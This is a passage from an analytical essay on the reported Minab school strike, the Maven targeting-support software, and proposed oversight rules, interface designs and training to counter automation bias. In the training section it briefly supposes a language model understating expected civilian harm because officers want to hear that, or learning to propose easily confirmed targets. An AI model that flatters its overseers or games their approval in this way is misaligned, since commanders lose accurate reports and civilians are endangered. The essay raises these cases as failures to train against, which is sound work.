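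This argument shows only what AI could have done. According to the same sources, the military uses computer vision to compare old and new pictures of a fixed target only after a human reviewer has noticed something odd. So the software might have detected the new walls, but only if someone already had a doubt. Much of the account also describes how the United States normally chooses such targets. Albergotti's sources thought the compound had probably been on a list for years, and they did not know whether anyone had requested the comparison.

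They were probably right about the list. The Post reported that planners had added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, so software could have proposed the school as a new target. But if an analyst was already disputing the building's classification in 2019, the mistake predated both the campaign and Maven's language model.

In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then recommended attacking it on the first day. Some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm,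 whose team had lost staff, did not assess the site.

The newsletter Erfan announced this under the headline that the Pentagon "blames AI", which is too strong, because overreliance on AI was only one of the reported causes and the Pentagon itself has published nothing. Bloomberg also did not report that Maven ordered the attack. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. That is very likely true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, since a person who trusts a recommendation too much also makes the final decision.

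The March and September accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. The false label came from people and an old database. Maven treated the label as correct and included the school in a ranked list. Because the recommendation was new and came from an advanced system, staff may have assumed that someone or something had recently checked the old information behind it.

Officials reportedly ignored the software's alerts about old intelligence, which complicates the claim that they relied on it too much. If they accepted its recommendations but dismissed its warnings, they trusted it selectively. Both choices saved time, which suggests that pressure to finish the list may have mattered more than anyone's general attitude to AI. Telling staff to be more sceptical of software would not have led them to act on the warnings.

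It is harder to say whether the school would have survived without Maven. The entry was wrong before Maven used it, and planners working by hand might have picked the same building. But if CSIS is right that Maven made the pace of the first day possible, a campaign without it would have had to postpone most targets, and the school might have been among them. A planner who spent hours on a list would also have had a better chance of noticing a playground. Speed is therefore a more plausible cause than an error in Maven's calculations, for which there is no public evidence.

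Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, holds the command responsible. He told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected career and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Central Command was therefore using software that multiplied the number of targets, although the targeting profession had been shrinking for years.

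### The unpublished inquiry

A preliminary American assessment in March found the United States at fault, and the military opened a formal investigation. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the investigation would take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike. On 19 May, Cooper told Congress that it was "coming to an end". *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported renewed pressure from Congress in July to release the findings. By then Central Command was reviewing them, and Hegseth said only that the report would come out at the appropriate time. President Trump said he had not read it and did not think the United States was responsible.

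The UN mission published its own conclusions in September. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, it found that the United States had intentionally targeted the school building, and it rejected the idea that a missile meant for the neighbouring base had gone astray. The Americans may still not have known that the building was a school, because an officer who enters its coordinates believing it to be a naval facility also targets it intentionally.

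News reports disagree about which war crime the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed. Anzalone and Shalev quote a passage about launching an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes one about making a civilian object the object of an attack. The difference matters for the officers concerned, because a charge of deliberately attacking a civilian object normally depends on whether they knew what the building was. The 2019 note would be important evidence only if it had reached them. Human Rights Watch's criticism doesn't depend on what the officers knew. It says that even if nobody meant to hit a school, the military had to take all feasible precautions and clearly did not.

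On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to give a release date for the American inquiry by the 26th. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections. *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) also covered the plan. By 23 October, the Pentagon had neither published the inquiry nor announced a release date. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Defense Department took less than a month to accept responsibility and describe its mistakes.

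The inquiry could settle much of the dispute about Maven if it includes the system's logs. They might show who opened the school's file in the days before the strike, how long they kept it open, and whether the screen displayed the pictures' age.

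## Rules, system design and training meant to make oversight work

The United States has a detailed policy on weapons that choose their own targets, but no comparable policy on software that recommends targets to a person. The Pentagon issued the weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

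Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons systems, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on. Such a weapon must allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Pentagon's own account, adds that the people who authorise or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Senior officials review most such weapons before development and again before fielding, but can waive the review for urgent military need.

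The 2023 version expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart of the decisions a programme must pass and a working group to oversee the process. Experts told Breaking Defense that this made the policy clearer without adding major new limits. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that studies weapons treaties, noted that it still did not explain "appropriate levels of human judgment". Without a definition, it is hard to show that anyone has fallen short of the standard, though some vagueness is reasonable because a ship's missile defences need different supervision from a drone hunting for trucks.

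DOD's 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. These include weapons that find, point out and rank possible targets. Maven does much the same, but it isn't part of any one weapon. If an officer takes coordinates from Maven and fires a missile at them, the directive can apply to the missile but not to the program that proposed the coordinates. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, attribute this gap to a mistaken belief that software preserves human judgment as long as it doesn't carry out the strike.

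The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to be public. The memorandum does not mention decision support.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or commands one from elsewhere. This would cover a future version of Maven that sent drones to attack by itself, but not Maven as officials describe it now, because a person still orders each strike.

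Rosen and Anderson-Samways would close the gap more directly by adding rules on decision support to the directive. Under these rules, one named person would be accountable for each engagement in which AI helped generate the target. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. The system would keep readable logs, and lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare".

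The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Such records would help investigators find out what an officer saw before approving a strike like the one in Minab. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

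Even clear rules need enforcement. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October report by a congressional watchdog. Officials acknowledged that AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines. The projects surveyed included work on target recognition.

### The Political Declaration and the Geneva talks

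The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what the systems can and cannot do. The training should help them make judgments that fit the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

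The declaration sensibly includes the people who approve the use of a system, because a commander can trust a ranked list as readily as an analyst trusts a label. But it isn't binding, and it doesn't specify how much training to give or how to test whether the training worked. Human Rights Watch criticises declarations of this kind for using abstract language about "responsibility", which may obscure duties that states already have.

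The main talks on binding rules take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of government experts has worked on lethal autonomous weapons. In October, the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 reported that wording on human control and protection had disappeared from the group's draft after three years of discussion (*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나*, 2026). Before the November conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* whether it would be another missed opportunity.

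On 21 November the conference agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and states left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

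Decision support falls outside these talks unless the negotiators widen their scope. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish the two by how they can cause harm. An autonomous drone that mistakes a drilling rig for a launcher can attack at once, whereas the same mistake by decision support software causes harm only if a person acts on it. They add that the distinction can be less clear in practice, depending on how forces use the software.

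Blanchard and Bruun describe three options for states: add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between the technologies could justify any of these. Adding decision support to the existing talks would use expertise that the Geneva group already has, but would add another subject of disagreement to a slow negotiation. A separate process could cover the whole targeting cycle, including planning months before an attack, but states would first have to agree to create one.

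States discussed military AI more broadly in June 2026, in informal exchanges requested by the UN General Assembly. Human Rights Watch used the occasion to call for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have rules on matters such as data quality and human control. A moratorium would reduce the risk of targeting mistakes being made in large numbers. It might also stop armed forces from using software to discover that an old target is now a school, depending on what counts as a "basis" for a decision.

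### Whether existing law is enough

Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that such systems do more than assist people. Drawing on reports of Israel's targeting in Gaza, they argue that software now helps to identify, select and nominate targets, which can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that matter legally. They focus on the duty to take feasible precautions.

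The covered truck example shows how software could erode this duty without anyone openly abandoning it. An analyst working by hand has to compare radar returns, radio traffic and older pictures to conclude that the truck is a launcher, and this comparison also verifies the conclusion. If a program supplies the conclusion, the analyst may check only that the folder is complete, yet still sign the box marked "verified". Dorsey and Bo say cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort oversight in this way.

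Human Rights Watch makes a related argument about what counts as "feasible". An attacker surprised by a missile launch may have only seconds to check. But an attacker who has less time for each target because they chose a faster method cannot use that as an excuse. If this reading is right, commanders who plan a thousand strikes for a day of their own choosing must also plan the time or staff to verify them.

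Opponents of special rules for software argue that existing law and command responsibility are enough. In their view, the duty of precaution applies whatever tools a force uses, so a commander who approves a target without making a feasible check has already broken it. They argue that special rules would only repeat that duty in technical terms that soon go out of date. The White House memorandum reflects some of this thinking when it describes public trust in the military as "rooted in an unbroken chain of command and accountability".

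Both sides accept that the law already binds the commander, and they disagree mainly about whether a general duty is enough to make people check. On that question, the case for relying on command responsibility is weaker. Under international criminal law, commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did not act. But an analyst who honestly believes that a school is a barracks has usually committed no war crime, so the doctrine may not apply to the commander. The state remains responsible for an unlawful attack, and the armed force can still discipline people for negligence.

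Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls for rules that reach beyond individual human intent. The argument concerns autonomous weapons, but it applies at least as well to a mistake spread across a database, a program and several reviewers. An army could do part of this without a treaty by requiring checks in its own regulations. Outsiders would still need to know whether anyone followed them, and the Pentagon has not published its inquiry into Minab.

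### Asking for a judgment before showing the advice

Maven shows its label first. The software could instead show the analyst the picture without the label, and reveal the label only after the analyst has entered an answer such as "launcher", "drilling rig" or "can't tell". If the answer and the label differed, a second analyst would look at the picture.

The evidence for this measure is fairly good, though none of it comes from targeting. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti reviewed, people who judged first were less likely to agree with an AI that was wrong. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several designs that made 199 people think before accepting advice about food. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. Tired analysts might well defeat such a design by choosing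 "can't tell" every time.

An army could do this for nominated targets but not for every image, because detectors are useful largely for searching images that nobody has time to open. Twenty reviewers spending two minutes on each nomination could get through 1,000 in an hour and 40 minutes. The army could also use the saved answers to measure how often analysts abandon a right answer for a wrong one, a figure that no armed force appears to have published.

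### Showing where the data came from and how old it is

A target file can look newer than it is. Suppose an officer reviewed a building's entry last month, using a 2019 picture to confirm a description written in 2012. If the screen shows only the date of the last review, the file looks a month old. The screen should also show the dates of the picture and of the evidence that the building is military. The number of sources can mislead too, because five reports copied from one database entry amount to a single source.

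Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a system that lists the sources and confidence level for each recommendation. They also want future systems to keep a readable record of the model's reasoning. The sources are probably more useful to a reviewer, who can open a photograph and check its date. A language model's written reasoning can sound convincing without matching the process that produced the answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recognise this problem and ask the Pentagon to require records that are faithful as well as readable.

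People can ignore the date shown on intelligence, and officials reportedly dismissed alerts about old intelligence before the strike in Minab. A stricter design would block approval until somebody obtained a new image or wrote down why the old one was good enough. People could still type a meaningless reason, but an investigator could later ask them about it.

The threshold for an alert also matters. If 700 of 1,000 targets have pictures more than a month old, flagging all 700 barely helps officers decide which to check first. Alerts would be rarer and deserve more attention if they covered only fixed buildings near homes, and only when nobody had confirmed the building's military use for a year.

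### Vetting by people with other sources

Target vetting is optional under American doctrine. According to Albergotti, people also usually review targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and ask for a computer comparison of satellite images if they notice something odd.

An army could reverse that order. Software would compare old and new pictures of every fixed target, and people would then vet the ones that had changed. If the software flagged 100 of 1,000 buildings and each took an hour to investigate, 20 vetters could finish in five hours. The software would need to look for changes such as new entrances and playgrounds, and it would miss a clinic that had opened inside a building that looked the same from outside. Vetting a small random sample of the unflagged buildings would give a rough estimate of how often this happens.

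The proposal to review each target at every stage could produce six signatures based on one outdated record. To avoid this, the vetters would have to use sources other than the original file, and preferably reach their own conclusion before seeing the first analyst's. Any doubt they raised would also have to suspend the target until someone resolved it.

The Pentagon objects that vetting every target would overstretch the agencies. This objection is strong for launchers and other moving targets, but weaker for buildings that have been on file for years, because the agencies can vet those before a war starts. No armed force has published a trial comparing mandatory and optional vetting, so the case for making it mandatory rests on how errors arise and on individual disasters.

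### Limits on tempo

Human Rights Watch wants the speed and scale of AI-assisted operations to stay within what their users can mentally handle. A force could do this by setting a minimum average review time. With 20 reviewers always on duty and an average of 30 minutes per target, it could approve at most 960 targets a day. A commander who wanted to strike 2,000 in a day would need more reviewers or more time.

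The rule should set an average time rather than a fixed one, because an officer can dismiss an obvious lorry in seconds but may need hours for a doubtful building. It would also need an exception for defence against incoming missiles and for launchers about to fire. Commanders might stretch that exception to cover ordinary targets, so somebody would have to check how often they used it.

Supporters of faster targeting reply that delay also gets people killed, because an enemy can move launchers or attack first. This is true of many targets, but it is a weak reason to rush a decision about a building that will be in the same place next week. Extra time alone won't make officers look harder either, since they can spend 30 minutes on the same mistaken file. Limiting the pace of targeting is therefore useful mainly with better sources.

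### Training with known errors

Most people who propose reforms ask for more training. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators, commanders and technical staff to learn how these systems fail. Their examples go beyond mislabelled vehicles to a language model that might understate the expected harm to civilians because that is what officers want to hear, and a system that might learn to propose minor targets because analysts confirm them easily. The White House memorandum also ordered a national security curriculum on AI, including its limitations, within 120 days.

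A lecture on automation bias may have little effect. The West Point study can't show that education made the cadets more careful, though people in the hiring experiment looked at the data more often after a warning about system errors.

Practice at catching errors seems more promising, because it gives people the feedback that real targeting rarely provides. Airport security already uses software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real luggage, then shows screeners whether they caught them. A targeting exercise could do the same with a drilling rig labelled as a launcher, a school labelled as a barracks, and a launcher the software had missed. The right labels should greatly outnumber the wrong ones, or officers will learn to distrust a system that is usually right.

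Instructors should score both how many of the software's mistakes officers catch and how many good recommendations they reject, since an officer who rejected everything would catch every false target. They could also have officers sometimes work without the software, as Bainbridge proposed for plant operators. *Defining Autonomy* recommends building such software into exercises from the first day, so that doctrine develops alongside the technology. This would also let a force discover bad habits before a war.

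### Tracking errors after strikes

To find mistakes that the early damage assessment misses, a force has to check later whether the target was what the file described, using other evidence such as local reports, hospital records or newer pictures. It then has to trace any error to its source. If the model misread a picture, the force may need to retrain it, but if a database entry was outdated, the force has to correct it and find other targets that rely on the same record.

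The Senate committee's bill would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially valuable because they add the errors reviewers caught to the record of those they missed. If reviewers had stopped 30 wrong targets and later investigations had found 10 that they missed, a force would know that reviewers had caught at most three-quarters of the errors. The true share could be much lower, since investigations don't find every mistaken strike.

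Developers should choose carefully which of these records they train on. If they reward a system whenever an analyst accepts its suggestion, it may learn to propose targets that analysts accept readily, even if they are invalid. Investigations after a strike give a better signal, but they cost more and their findings arrive late. Thequality of that signal also depends on the force taking outside reports seriously. In Somalia, Africa Command has acknowledged far fewer civilian deaths than Airwars has counted, so a repository built only on the command's findings might have missed many errors.

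### How Maven changed after Minab

The Pentagon has reportedly adopted some of these ideas. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, a September 2026 summary of reporting by Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. The military has also added more open-source data about civilian activity near targets and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

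These changes fit what went wrong, because a search of public sources could have contradicted the military's record of the school.

Maven cannot correct the authoritative intelligence databases by itself. If it detects a playground at a site listed as a "naval facility", it can warn an analyst, but the false entry stays until the responsible agency changes it. Another planner might then use the same entry in software that lacks the new checks, or the building might reappear on a later target list. Pentagon officials also say that Maven does not select or remove targets independently, so somebody still has to act on the warning.

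Letting the software rewrite the database would be risky, because an enemy could create a website for an imaginary school, or edit a public map, to get a missile depot taken off the list. Similar false information could also lead the software to mark a real school as military. It would be safer for Maven to suspend the target everywhere as soon as it found a serious contradiction, and for the agency that owns the record to be required to resolve it by a deadline. None of the reported changes clearly does this.

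Nobody has published how many false entries the new checks have found or how many warnings analysts have dismissed. Those figures would show much more about the reforms than the number of software changes does. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that wrong intelligence could lead to another disaster.

### Whether AI can protect civilians

Larry Lewis, who founded the AI centre at the Center for Naval Analyses, has long argued that armed forces could use AI to reduce harm to civilians. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski proposed software to address specific causes of such harm. It could warn staff that people had walked into the area after the civilian toll was estimated, or that the vehicle on the screen was no longer the one an analyst had identified. It could also recognise protective symbols such as a red cross.

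These uses suit machines, which can watch a street continuously while a tired operator concentrates on one truck. They also make some errors less dangerous, because a false warning about civilians usually delays a strike, whereas a false label on a target can start one. Missed warnings are still dangerous if crews come to treat the absence of a warning as proof that a street is empty.

Lewis told Newsweek that this hope depends on armed forces asking for such features and studying the effects of operations that use AI. A force has to make protecting civilians one of a targeting tool's tasks and measure whether the software does it, because an accurate detector alone does not protect them.

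Palantir now makes a similar case for its own products. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links the company's focus on protecting civilians to the challenge it faces in a divided Washington. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm in its early years in Somalia, and no public data show that the version updated after Minab does. The updates could still save lives, and a commercial motive doesn't make Palantir's claim false. The company could support the claim by asking the Pentagon to release the number of strikes the new warnings stopped or changed.

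American policy in 2026 has competing aims. The White House memorandum promises "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" and calls for rigorous testing of AI, but it also blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Under the policy, suppliers cannot keep the ability to disable or degrade systems that the forces depend on. The military has good reason to prevent a company from switching off its software during a war, but this rule also removes one outside check on how the military uses that software.

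Despite the memorandum's support for testing, the Pentagon's budget request for the coming year would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds. The Senate bill, meanwhile, would have that office check AI systems against adaptive enemies. Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces already adopt AI faster than they can test it, and that the battlefield has become the testing ground.

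The Pentagon has also cut its civilian-protection staff, and Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting lists those cuts among the causes of the Minab strike. Software could take over some of the lost work, such as comparing a target list with public maps, but it could not call a local aid group to ask when a clinic opened. If it produced 200 warnings a day, the remaining staff would have to decide which ones justified stopping an attack.
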